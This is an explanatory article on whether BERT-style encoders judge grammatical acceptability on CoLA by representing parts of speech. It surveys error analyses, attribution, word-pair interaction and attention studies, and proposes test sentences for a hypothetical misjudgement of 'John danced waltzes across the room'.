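# Do BERT-style models judge grammar by representing parts of speech?

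## What is BERT, and how does it come to judge grammar?

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a neural network that processes text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT* how to train such a network once on a large body of plain text and then adapt it to a particular task with little extra computation. BERT is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole sentence at once and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each unit of the text.

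Researchers have adapted BERT to judge grammar. The adapted model receives an English sentence and labels it acceptable or unacceptable. Sometimes the label is wrong, and a natural explanation is that the model mistook a noun for a verb. Jacqueline Harding gives the hypothetical example of a BERT model that mislabels "John danced waltzes across the room". One might say that the model confused the noun "waltzes" with the verb in "she waltzes every Friday". Whether such an explanation can be true of a network, and whether BERT uses parts of speech to judge grammar at all, depends on what the model computes between receiving the sentence and producing the label.

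### From sentence to label

Devlin and colleagues built two versions of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens. A rarer word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a special token at each end of the sentence. If all six words of Harding's sentence are in the vocabulary, the model receives eight tokens.

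For each token, the model then looks up three vectors and adds them together. They encode which token it is, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second passage (BERT also accepts pairs of passages). At this point the vector for "waltzes" depends only on the word and its position, so it doesn't distinguish the noun from the verb.

Any separation has to arise in the layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sentence. The layer then transforms each token's mixture separately. The output is a new vector of 768 numbers for each token, called its activation at that layer. "Danced" on the left and "across" on the right can both alter the activation of "waltzes". In OpenAI's GPT, a model from the same period with nearly the same design, only the words to the left could alter it.

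For eight tokens, the model's 12 layers produce 96 activations, or 73,728 numbers, none of them labeled. If the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, it must have done so through some pattern in these numbers and that pattern's effect on later layers.

The label itself comes from a very small classifier, whose only input is the first token's activation at the last layer. Writing this activation as C and the classifier's weights as W, the two probabilities are

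softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax turns any two scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels, W holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. The activation of "waltzes" never enters the classifier directly. It can influence the label only if self-attention carries its effect to the first token in some later layer, and at the last layer it has no influence left.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT first learns from unlabeled text, 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. During this stage, called pretraining, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from their surroundings. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". It replaces the word with a blank 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%.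 The model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to make the original word more probable. Because any visible word might be a substitute, the procedure shapes the activations of all tokens, not just the blanks.

No one ever marks "hairy" as an adjective. Its part of speech still matters to the prediction, because an adjective fits after "my dog is" far more often than a verb like "devours" does. A model could use this pattern by tracking parts of speech, or by learning many facts about which particular words occur together. Researchers have looked for parts of speech in the activations by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict them.

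BERT is also pretrained to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original document. It makes this prediction from the first token's activation, which later feeds the acceptability classifier. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish encoder, treats this as an important advantage. Masked-word prediction never hides the first token, so without the two-passage task nothing trains its activation directly. Three newer Turkish encoders that lack the task score 4 to 15 points lower on acceptability than an older Turkish BERT. The missing task looks doubtful as a general explanation for lower scores, because ModernBERT, an English encoder that also lacks it, outscores BERT on English acceptability.

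Fine-tuning then trains the classifier's new weights and all of BERT's existing parameters on labelled sentences. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data in batches of 32. For the standard acceptability corpus, which has 8,551 training sentences, that is about 800 updates, compared with one million in pretraining. Most of what the finished model has learned about English must therefore come from pretraining. But fine-tuning changes every layer, so a finding about the activations of pretrained BERT need not hold for the fine-tuned model.

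### CoLA and its labels

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced that corpus, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), whose sentences come from 23 linguistics publications. Linguists support their arguments with short constructed examples and put an asterisk before the ones that speakers reject. CoLA contains 10,657 such sentences, of which 70.5% are acceptable. The largest sources are an undergraduate syntax textbook, a reference work on the properties of English verbs and a 1967 dissertation on the limits of question formation.

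Wherever possible, the labels are the judgements of the linguists who published the sentences. "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is labelled acceptable, and "many evidence was provided" is labelled unacceptable. Because the linguists wrote each example to isolate one construction, an unacceptable sentence tends to have a single identifiable fault and to differ little from an acceptable one.

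A sentence can be unacceptable because of its word forms ("Maryann should leaving"), its structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and") or its meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, sentences that only lack some intended reading, sentences that break schoolbook rules such as the ban on final prepositions, and sentences with impossible words like "arrivable". They also replaced rare words and completed fragments. They reserved six of the 23 sources for the development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and score a model, to test whether it has learned more than the habits of particular authors.

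CoLA records acceptability rather than grammaticality. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of some formal grammar generate it, and acceptable if native speakers intuitively find it good. Most grammars generate "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", for example, but most people reject it. In the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded, linguists treat acceptability as evidence for a theory that predicts grammaticality, so a model with a good CoLA score has matched the evidence but may not contain anything like the theory.

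The labels are a little noisy. When Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences, the majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. They attributed one or two percentage points of this to errors in scanning the source texts, and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. Some of a model's "errors" will be disagreements of the same kind.

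### Why accuracy is the wrong score

A program that labels every sentence acceptable is right about 70% of the time on CoLA. For this reason Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a widely used collection of nine language tasks that includes CoLA, follow the corpus's creators in scoring it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

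TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the model accepts and TN the number of unacceptable ones that it rejects. FP counts the unacceptable sentences it accepts, FN the acceptable ones it rejects. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing earns 0. Take three invented classifiers and 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable:

| Classifier | Acceptable sentences accepted (of 70) | Unacceptable sentences rejected (of 30) | Accuracy | MCC |
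|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 (by convention) |
| B | 68 | 3 | 71% | 0.15 |
| C | 50 | 21 | 71% | 0.39 |

B and C are equally accurate, but B misses nine faulty sentences in ten and C finds most of them. The same thing happens with real models. Warstadt and colleagues list several pre-BERT systems in the 2019 version of their paper. On test sentences from familiar sources, one has an accuracy of 72.8% and a coefficient of 0.196. Another is slightly less accurate, at 72.6%, but its coefficient of 0.278 shows that it is clearly better at judging grammar.

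### Scores, then and now

Papers usually multiply the coefficient by 100. In 2018 BERT-base scored 52.1 on the CoLA test set and BERT-large scored 60.5, compared with 45.4 for OpenAI's GPT and 35.0 for the best system before GPT. These figures are Matthews correlations, as GLUE prescribes, although Devlin and colleagues' table caption implies that they are accuracies. Judging every sentence acceptable would give an accuracy above 52.1%.

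Recent papers instead report scores on the development set, usually the best from a search over training settings, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2018. BERT-base scores 59.0 on the development set. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) collects scores for its own encoder and a range of others, and *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for a much smaller one, EdgeCoder.

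| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | CoLA, development set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 59.0 |
| BERT-large | 334 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 68.0 |
| ModernBERT, smaller | 149 | 65.1 |
| ModernBERT, larger | 395 | 71.4 |
| NeoBERT | 222 | 66.2 |
| Ettin, larger | 395 | 71.3 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder, larger | 355 | 66.8 |
| UltraBERT, larger | 380 | 71.2 |
| EdgeCoder | 31 | 64.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the figures come from different laboratories' fine-tuning runs. BERT-large, for example, scores below BERT-base here, though it scored well above it on the 2018 test set. The overall rise since BERT is real, and the best encoders now score about as high as the five students' majority verdict, whose coefficient was 0.713. This is not quite parity with people, because the students judged only 200 sentences and had no training on CoLA's labels, while each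 model had thousands of labelled examples.

Park and colleagues took an encoder trained by masked-word prediction and trained it further on replaced-token detection, in which a second network swaps some words for plausible alternatives and the encoder must tell whether each token is original. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other GLUE tasks changed by half a point. Park and colleagues conclude that CoLA and replaced-token detection call for the same kind of judgement, so the CoLA score reflects the form of pretraining more than the encoder's general quality. Practice at spotting out-of-place words evidently raised the score, but the score doesn't show whether the encoder spots them by their grammatical category.

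### Competence

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the often imperfect use of that knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA to test the linguistic competence of neural networks, and they warn that success in applied language tasks does not entail knowledge of grammar. A model's "competence" can mean just a reliable ability to tell good sentences from bad across many constructions, including unfamiliar ones, or it can mean whatever inside the model produces that ability. A CoLA score is evidence of that ability, while the claim that a model judges grammar by representing parts of speech is about what produces it.

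Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that experiments can constrain hypotheses about competence if they control what a model learns from or intervene on its internal workings. He considers it premature to dismiss language models, as some theorists do, on the grounds that they capture only patterns of usage and so have no bearing on competence. On this view, how a model judges grammar internally is an empirical question, though more test scores will not answer it.

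### Parts of speech

A word's part of speech is its grammatical category in its sentence, so the same spelling can have different parts of speech. For example, "waltzes" is a noun in "they danced waltzes" and a verb in "she waltzes". The number of categories depends on the tagset, the list of labels that annotators choose from.

Coarse tagsets are designed for use across many languages. *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (2011) has 12 tags: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, adpositions (prepositions and their counterparts that follow the noun), numerals, conjunctions, particles, punctuation and a class for everything else. *Counting trees* (2025) lists all 17 tags in Universal Dependencies, a later annotation scheme. That scheme has separate tags for auxiliary verbs, proper nouns, interjections and symbols, and splits conjunctions into coordinating and subordinating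 ones.

The Penn Treebank, a large annotated corpus of English, uses a much finer tagset of about 45 tags. Most of the extra tags mark inflection. A coarse tagset labels "waltzes" as a noun or a verb, while Penn labels it as a plural noun or a third-person singular present verb. *CGELBank* (2022), an annotation project with only 11 tags, found that merging the finer Penn tags still did not make the schemes match exactly. The "to" of "to leave" has its own tag in Penn, but it is a particle in Universal Dependencies and a subordinator in CGELBank. Whether a model is wrong to treat "to" as a particle, for example, therefore depends on the scheme used to judge it.

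Experiments on BERT use both coarse and fine part-of-speech tags. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which examines what information BERT uses to predict words, includes a set of each. The choice of tags affects which grammar judgments parts of speech can explain. "Maryann should leaving" and "Maryann should leave" have the same coarse tags: proper noun, auxiliary, verb. A model that had only these tags would have to give both sentences the same label. The Penn tags distinguish "leaving" from "leave", so a model that had them could reject the first sentence and accept the second.

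## Which sentences do BERT-style models misjudge?

Researchers have mostly studied BERT's grammatical errors by grouping test sentences by construction and scoring the model on each group. Warstadt and Bowman did this for all 1,043 sentences of the CoLA development set in their 2019 paper, *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*. One of them labeled each sentence by hand for 13 broad classes of syntactic phenomena, divided into 59 narrower ones. The classes overlap, and the average sentence belongs to about three of them.

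Warstadt and Bowman compared BERT-large with OpenAI's GPT and with the best earlier system, a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions. They trained each model 20 times from different random starting points, and excluded five BERT runs that failed completely, with a coefficient of 0. On the CoLA test set, the average coefficient was 0.582 for BERT's remaining runs, 0.528 for GPT and 0.320 for the recurrent network.

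Part of this gap comes from how the models were trained. Fine-tuning adjusted all of BERT's parameters, while the baseline's encoder stayed fixed and only a small classifier on top of it learned from CoLA. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter. With BERT-base fixed and a linear classifier on top, the model scored 0.037 on development sentences from familiar sources and 0.082 on those from unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.580 and 0.536.

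### Easy and hard constructions

Warstadt and Bowman plotted the scores for each class of sentence without printing the values, so their study shows the order of difficulty but not the exact scores. All three models did best on the 87 "simple" sentences, such as "Bo ate an apple". Each model scored near its own average on sentences whose verbs have unusual arguments, including passives ("The book was read") and verbs with two objects ("Sue gave Dan a book").

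Sentences with questions or relative clauses were among the hardest to judge. BERT and GPT beat the baseline by an especially wide margin on sentences that link distant words, such as "Bo tries to love himself", but barely beat it on sentences with optional modifiers, such as "Sue exercises in the morning". BERT's score fell steadily as sentences got longer, except among the very shortest and longest.

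Warstadt and Bowman suggest that "What do you think I ate?" is difficult because "what" is the object of "ate" but stands at the other end of the sentence. Every word has an obvious part of speech, and a model could label them all correctly and still fail to link "what" to "ate". None of these errors points to confusion between nouns and verbs.

They also caution that their results are correlational. Each class contains only sentences that linguists happened to write about, and many of the embedded questions come from a single article on sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who". In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) scored a fine-tuned BERT-base separately on the six sources it had not seen in training, and the coefficient ranged from 0.104 to 0.711. Some of a construction's apparent difficulty may therefore come from the source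 of its examples.

The order of difficulty holds only partly in other languages. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese corpus modelled on CoLA, reports an average score of 0.599 on simple sentences from unfamiliar sources and 0.248 on all other phenomena. In Italian, however, simple sentences were not the easiest class. *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (2021) attributes this to the annotation, because only 23% of the sentences marked as simple had no other label. On that 23% alone, the Italian BERT's score rose to 0.455.

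### Agreement and inflection

Errors in agreement and inflection bear more directly on parts of speech, because fine-grained tags record these distinctions. The first version of Warstadt and Bowman's study, *Grammatical Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019), had an additional class, omitted from the final version, for sentences with a wrong word form, a clash of meaning, or an extra or missing word. Every model did worst on this class, and Warstadt and Bowman concluded that the models had hardly learned agreement at all.

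The low scores were partly a product of the arithmetic. The class contained only unacceptable sentences, which leaves the Matthews coefficient undefined, so Warstadt and Bowman added one acceptable sentence that every model had judged correctly. If a model rejects k of N faulty sentences, its coefficient is then

MCC = √[k / (N(N − k + 1))]

Sixty-two sentences had errors of inflection or agreement. A model that rejected 56 of them, or 90%, would score only 0.36, well below BERT's overall average. Comparing models on these sentences is safer, since all the models are scored with the same formula, and BERT did no better than the recurrent baseline.

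Plain error counts avoid this problem. Nayak and Timmapathini (2021), in *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability*, ran a fine-tuned BERT-base on five sets of short sentences, each of which tests one contrast:

| Contrast | Acceptable / unacceptable example | Sentences | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | i surprised myself / i surprised himself | 144 | 44 (31%) |
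| Subject–verb agreement | the boy is here / the boy are here | 676 | 200 (30%) |
| Word order | michael read the book / michael the book read | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Causative alternation | rebecca saw the play / the play saw | 182 | 20 (11%) |
| Question formation | what did rebecca read? / what did rebecca read the book? | 520 | 4 (1%) |

The examples illustrate the contrasts and are not recorded errors. The model is weak on agreement even in very short sentences. It had almost no trouble with questions when they were short and uniform, which supports the idea that distance and complexity made questions hard in CoLA.

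The Penn part-of-speech tags distinguish "is" from "are" and singular nouns from plural ones, so a model that had these tags could reject "the boy are here". If it accepts the sentence, it may have the wrong tag for a word, or it may have the right tags and fail to compare them. But "myself" and "himself" have the same Penn tag, so even perfect tagging would not let a model tell apart two sentences that differ only in that word.

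Russian classifiers show a similar weakness. *RuCoLA* (2022), a Russian acceptability corpus, reports that language models tend to accept sentences with faulty agreement or the wrong grammatical case. One example it gives is "Kakim vami viditsja buduschee strany?", which roughly means "How do you see the country's future?" The verb requires the dative pronoun "vam", but the sentence uses the instrumental "vami". Both forms are pronouns, so a model could accept the sentence without mistaking any word's part of speech.

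### Missed faults and false alarms

AlMarri's figures also show which way BERT tends to err. He removed duplicates and sentences with contradictory labels from the development set, which left 1,018 sentences. (In the training set, 11 sentences appeared once as acceptable and once as unacceptable.) He reports overall accuracy and also balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on acceptable and unacceptable sentences. From these two figures one can work out the individual error counts:

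| Sources | Acceptable sentences rejected | Unacceptable sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 31 of 361 | 55 of 160 |
| Unfamiliar | 30 of 339 | 64 of 158 |

About two thirds of the errors are missed faults, even though AlMarri's model was trained with extra weight on unacceptable sentences, which are rarer. Mistaking a noun for a verb could cause either a missed fault or a false alarm, but it is an especially natural explanation for false alarms, where the model apparently detects a fault that isn't there. Missed faults may have a simpler explanation, that the model never learned to check for them.

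Newer encoders have overtaken those in the studies from 2019 to 2024, and acceptability research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly turned to other languages and other models. *DaLA* (2025), a Danish test set, puts exactly one error in each unacceptable sentence, so when a model accepts one, it is clear which error it missed. *M-GATE* (2026) uses sentences that linguists wrote about constructions absent from English, selected because they are difficult for current frontier models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict from a model's activations whether a whole sentence is grammatical, but this doesn't show what the model computes about each word.

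### Tests designed to mislead BERT

Natural examples vary in many ways at once. In 2021 Chaves and Richter, in *Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted*, constructed sentences to isolate particular weaknesses. Their first experiments tested word prediction rather than acceptability judgements. Chaves and Richter hid a verb and compared the probabilities that BERT-large gave to its singular and plural forms, as in "The engineers handling the asbestos removal from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". The subject, here "lawyer", always came right before the gap. They made the irrelevant nouns further to the left singular or plural independently of the subject.

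BERT always chose the correct verb in short sentences like "The lawyer ___ upset". Once two or more clauses came before a singular subject, it no longer reliably preferred the singular verb. It still got "was" and "were" right at every level of complexity, but with singular subjects it failed on "become", "seem", "get", "look" and "sound". Chaves and Richter suggest that frequency explains the difference, since sequences like "X said Y is" are 100 to 1,000 times more common in English text than ones like "X said Y seems". If so, BERT had learned which word sequences are common rather than a general rule about subjects and verbs.

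A second experiment put several clauses between the subject and its verb. These are the accuracies in the hardest condition:

| Model | be | seem | sound | look | get | become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 80% | 68% | 65% | 56% | 53% | 50% |
| GPT-2 medium | 100% | 100% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%. GPT-2, a later OpenAI model that predicts each word from the words before it, did better throughout. But the two models had different training texts and objectives, and Chaves and Richter warn that GPT-2 may simply have memorised more rare sequences. The sentences are also hard for people. When 52 participants chose between "was" and "were" in the same condition, they were right 77% of the time, slightly less often than BERT. The drop in BERT's accuracy from "be" to the other verbs is therefore the more informative failure.

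For their third experiment, Chaves and Richter fine-tuned BERT-base to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. It was over 98% accurate on pairs such as an active sentence and its passive. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective in one sentence of each pair with a word of the same part of speech but a different meaning. The model still labeled every pair that had originally been a paraphrase as one. For example, it labeled "It was a nun who a student insulted" and "A student insulted a cop" as paraphrases. It also did not distinguish "Mary thought we denied" from "we denied Mary thought".

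A model that compared only parts of speech and their arrangement would make the nun-and-cop mistake, but the training data could also explain it. Both sentences of every training pair used the same verb and the same two noun phrases, which either kept their roles or swapped them. The model could therefore get the right answer by tracking only one noun phrase, for example by checking whether "student" was the insulter in both sentences. The experiment shows that the model overlooked a word, but it doesn't show what the model relied on instead.

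### Attribution to single words

Other researchers have tried to explain acceptability judgements by measuring how much each word contributes to the output. Nayak and Timmapathini used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an artificial input in which every token's vector consists of zeros, then moves in small steps to the real sentence and adds up how strongly each number affects the output along the way. For the i-th number, the attribution is

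IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the real input, x′ is the input of zeros, α runs from 0 to 1 between them, and F is the model's score for the label it chose, before softmax. The sum over a token's 768 numbers gives the attribution of that token. Nayak and Timmapathini then added up the words in each phrase, using parse trees from a separate program, Stanford CoreNLP.

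In each of the five contrasts, 88% to 100% of the correctly judged sentences had a positive total. Of the 368 misjudged sentences, 157 (about 43%) had a negative total. This share ranged from 26% for subject–verb agreement to 100% for questions, which had only four errors. Nayak and Timmapathini interpret a negative total as a sign that the words count against the model's prediction. They propose using attributions in training to correct such errors, but did not test this.

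A negative total means only that the chosen label scored lower on the real sentence than on the all-zero input, which contains no words. This is because the attributions, summed over the whole input, equal F(x) − F(x′), the label's score for the sentence minus its score for the zeros. Nayak and Timmapathini rescaled the attributions, but this leaves the sign unchanged. The formula might also explain why typical acceptable sentences had totals close to zero and unacceptable ones had totals around 1. If the model already favours "acceptable" when the input has no words, an acceptable sentence can raise that label's score only slightly.

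A word's attribution does not reveal its category either. It is a single number for how far the word raised or lowered the score, and that number could be the same whether the model treated the word as a noun or a verb. The categories in the analysis come from the CoreNLP parser and are not always right. The most frequent tree for sentences like "rebecca saw the play" begins with a common noun, apparently because the parser mislabeled the lowercase name. That error is not evidence of how BERT treated "rebecca".

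### Interactions between pairs of words

Grammar depends on relations between words, which single-word scores cannot separate from the effects of the words themselves. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, therefore scored pairs of words in RoBERTa-base, an encoder closely related to BERT, after fine-tuning on CoLA. Their simplest method removes both words and measures the change in output:

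Γ(i, j) = v(x) − v(x without i and j)

Here v is the model's output, and a neutral token or a vector of zeros fills each gap.

Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether the scores followed grammatical structure by using dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. For each word, they ranked the parent against the other words in the sentence by strength of interaction. A result of 1 means that the parent always had the strongest interaction, and random scores would give about 0.5. The simple method reached 0.757 when a neutral token filled the gaps, but only about 0.5 when random words did. A more elaborate method, designed to isolate the joint effect of two words, reached 0.746.

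The model's judgements thus depend to some degree on grammatically related pairs. But the match with the dependency tree correlated at only 0.14 with the model's acceptability prediction, and Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that dependency structure only partly drives the prediction. They also tested their methods on small artificial languages whose rules they knew. Filling the gaps with zeros worked poorly on those languages but was among the best options on CoLA, so the tests on artificial languages did not show which method to trust on English.

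A strong interaction between two words also doesn't show which part of speech the model assigned to each. In the "waltzes" example, "danced" and "waltzes" could interact strongly because the model treated "waltzes" as the object of "danced", or because it treated both words as conflicting verbs.

### Attention between kinds of words

In *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware of Lexical Categories*, Jang, Byun and Shin (2024) used self-attention weights, which are easy to read off, to compare content words, such as nouns and verbs, with function words, such as determiners and prepositions. In each layer, they averaged the weights, left out the special tokens, and found the other word to which each word gave the most weight. They then classified that word with a standard tagging program and counted how often it fell into each category.

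Fine-tuning on CoLA raised the last layer's score for function words from 0.38 to 0.73 and lowered its score for content words from 1.27 to 1.12. Jang and colleagues conclude that learning a grammatical task shifts attention towards function words. However, the largest shift came from fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which raised the function-word score from 0.17 to 0.61. They attribute this shift to the grammatical side of that task, but the result weakens the link between function words and judging grammar in particular.

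This analysis cannot detect confusion between nouns and verbs, because both count as content words. The categories, like the parse trees, come from an outside program. Jang and colleagues also measured attention between ordinary words in the last layer, which is too late to affect the label because the acceptability classifier reads only the first token's final activation.

Attention can also predict a judgement without explaining it. AlMarri summarised each of BERT's 144 attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention weights) with four statistics, such as how evenly the head spreads its weights. He gave a simple classifier only these 576 numbers, which do not identify any word or its category. The classifier scored higher than BERT on familiar sources (0.639 against 0.599) but lower on unfamiliar ones (0.508 against 0.545).

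## What could explain a single wrong judgement?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that a BERT model fine-tuned on CoLA rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" at test time. A researcher proposes that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This false alarm is the kind of error that confusing a noun with a verb explains most naturally.

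Harding uses this toy example to argue that nobody can assess the researcher's claim without an account of what it means for a model to represent a part of speech. The error is hypothetical, and Harding says the explanation need not be true or even plausible, since any actual explanation of a model's behaviour would be much more complex. Harding also allows that all such explanations might be misleading. We could then still describe how the network transforms vectors, or which outputs it gives for which inputs, but there would be no level in between at which it handles nouns and verbs. Harding finds the view that current models represent linguistic properties compelling, but the argument does not depend on it.

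### The sentence in the corpus

The sentence is in CoLA, with the label that the example assumes. Its label is 1, for acceptable, in Dwaraka's *CoLA raw dataset*, a copy of the corpus on the sharing site Hugging Face, and in a second copy on the same site.

The example is also wrong to treat this as a test sentence, because it is in the training set and a test is meant to use sentences that the model has not seen. The code "gj04" next to the sentence stands for a 2004 article by Adele Goldberg and Ray Jackendoff, according to *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), the documentation that comes with the files. The article is one of the 17 sources that supply the training set as well as part of the development and test sets. The public development file for these sources begins with "The sailors rode the breeze clear of the rocks". The "waltzes" sentence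 is in a different file, which can only be the training file.

Fine-tuning usually makes three passes over the training data, so BERT would be trained on the sentence three times, with the correct label, before being tested on it. It could still misjudge the sentence, but the error would be more surprising than Harding's example suggests. Removing the sentence and fine-tuning on the other 8,550 would avoid this problem.

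CoLA's sentence is probably an altered version of an older example, "John danced mazurkas across the room", with "waltzes" in place of "mazurkas". Rappaport Hovav and Levin discuss the older example in *An Event Structure Account of English Resultatives* (2001) and credit it to a 1997 work by Verspoor. CoLA contains only the 100,000 most frequent words of a large collection of British English, and Warstadt and colleagues replaced rarer words by hand, so that "unscrews" became "detaches" in one sentence. They may have replaced "mazurkas" in the same way, or Goldberg and Jackendoff may already have done so. The researcher's explanation is possible only with the new word, because "waltz" is a common verb and "mazurka" is not.

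### Five explanations

If a model does reject the sentence, the researcher's explanation has some initial appeal, because "waltzes across the room" is a good verb phrase. VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, gives "They waltzed across the room" as an example under *waltz-51.5*. If the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, the sentence would have one subject, two verbs in different tenses and no conjunction, which would be a good reason to reject it.

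But the model could also treat "waltzes" as a noun and reject the sentence because of its unusual pattern. When an English sentence has a verb, an object and a result phrase, the result normally applies to the object. If a dog licks a yogurt container clean, the container ends up clean, not the dog. In the "mazurkas" sentence, John is the one who ends up across the room. Verspoor used this sentence as a counterexample to the rule that result phrases always describe objects. Two referees of Rappaport Hovav and Levin's article defended the rule by arguing that the dance itself travels across the room as John performs it. Rappaport Hovav and Levin replied that passives can test this, because verbs whose complements describe the subject resist the passive. Native speakers mostly rejected passives of sentences like this one, including "Leapfrog was played across the park".

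The training set contains several accepted sentences with a similar pattern, such as "Bill followed the road into the forest" and "Fred tracked the leak to its source". A model could have learned the general pattern from these, or only that "follow" and "track" allow it. *The English Resultative as a Family of Constructions* (Goldberg and Jackendoff, 2004) argues that people have to learn and store many instances of such constructions individually. If so, examples with "follow" may not help much with "dance".

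The cause might instead be the word's spelling. BERT's vocabulary is much smaller than CoLA's, so the model splits many CoLA words into pieces. If "waltzes" is one of them, that combination of pieces may have been rare in the training data, and the model may give a low score to any sentence that contains it. This explanation competes with the researcher's only if the pieces lower the score directly. They could also lead the model to assign the word the wrong part of speech, since both plural nouns and present-tense verbs can end in "-es".

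A fourth possibility is that the sentence looks like ones the model learned to reject. CoLA's training set includes "Harry coughed us into a fit", "We yelled Harry hoarse" and "Bill cried Sue to sleep" from the same article, all labelled unacceptable. In each, a verb that rarely takes an object is followed by an object and a result. However, the set also includes "Bill sang Sue to sleep" and "The critics laughed the play off the stage" as acceptable, so this explanation is incomplete unless we know which resemblance matters. One could test it by deleting the first three sentences, fine-tuning the model again and checking whether it now accepts the "waltzes" sentence.

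Finally, the label might be contestable, in which case some speakers would share the model's judgement. The five students who disputed some of CoLA's labels never judged this sentence, because Warstadt and colleagues took their sample from the development sets. Rappaport Hovav and Levin report that they and some others find a companion example, "John swam laps to exhaustion", questionable, and they suspect this is because exhaustion is a state rather than a location. "Across the room" is a location, so their doubt does not extend to the dance example, and the case against the label is weak.

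### Test sentences

Small changes to the sentence can help separate these explanations. The table gives the label a model should assign if each explanation alone accounted for the wrong judgement. These labels are predictions, not results from any model.

| Test sentence | Wrong part of speech | Unusual pattern | Rare word pieces | Likeness to rejected sentences | Contestable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
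| John danced minuets across the room | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| John danced waltzes | unclear | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| John danced across the room | accept | accept | accept | unclear | accept |
| The band played two waltzes | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| John danced two waltzes across the room | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |

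The first sentence replaces "waltzes" with a dance name that is normally only a noun. VerbNet lists 20 verbs in the same class as "waltz", but not "minuet" or "mazurka". If the model accepts the new sentence, that supports a wrong part of speech as the explanation. A rejection would be harder to interpret, because "minuets" is probably rarer than "waltzes" and its rarity may have caused the rejection.

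Testing a larger set of words would be more reliable than testing one swap. According to VerbNet, "polkas", "tangos", "rumbas" and "foxtrots" can all be verbs, while "minuets", "mazurkas", "boleros" and "fandangos" are not on its list. An experimenter could check in a large corpus that the second group lacks verb uses, then match the two groups for frequency and number of word pieces. If the model confuses nouns with verbs, it should reject the first group more often.

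The researcher's explanation doesn't clearly predict how the model will judge "John danced waltzes", which drops the path phrase "across the room". That phrase may have made "waltzes" look like a verb, and without it the model might treat the word as a noun. If "danced waltzes" is enough to cause the confusion, the model will reject the short sentence too. Dropping the phrase is more useful for separating two of the rival explanations, because it removes the unusual pattern but also makes the sentence more like "They drank the pub" and "The professor talked us", which the training set labels unacceptable.

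"John danced across the room" is a control. If the model rejects it, the problem probably has nothing to do with "waltzes". We can't firmly predict the model's judgement here from similar training sentences, because the training set labels "The dog barked out of the room" unacceptable and "Bill rolled out of the room" acceptable.

The last two sentences put "two" before "waltzes", so "waltzes" can't be a verb. In "The band played two waltzes", only the word itself is unusual, so a rejection would suggest that the word's pieces cause the problem. "John danced two waltzes across the room" keeps the word and the unusual pattern, and adds only a sign that "waltzes" is a noun. If the model accepts this sentence but still rejects the original, then of the five explanations, only the researcher's predicts that result.

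The columns for an unusual pattern and a contestable label are identical. The two explanations differ only in whether speakers agree with the model's judgement, so distinguishing them requires asking speakers and can't be done from any output of the model.

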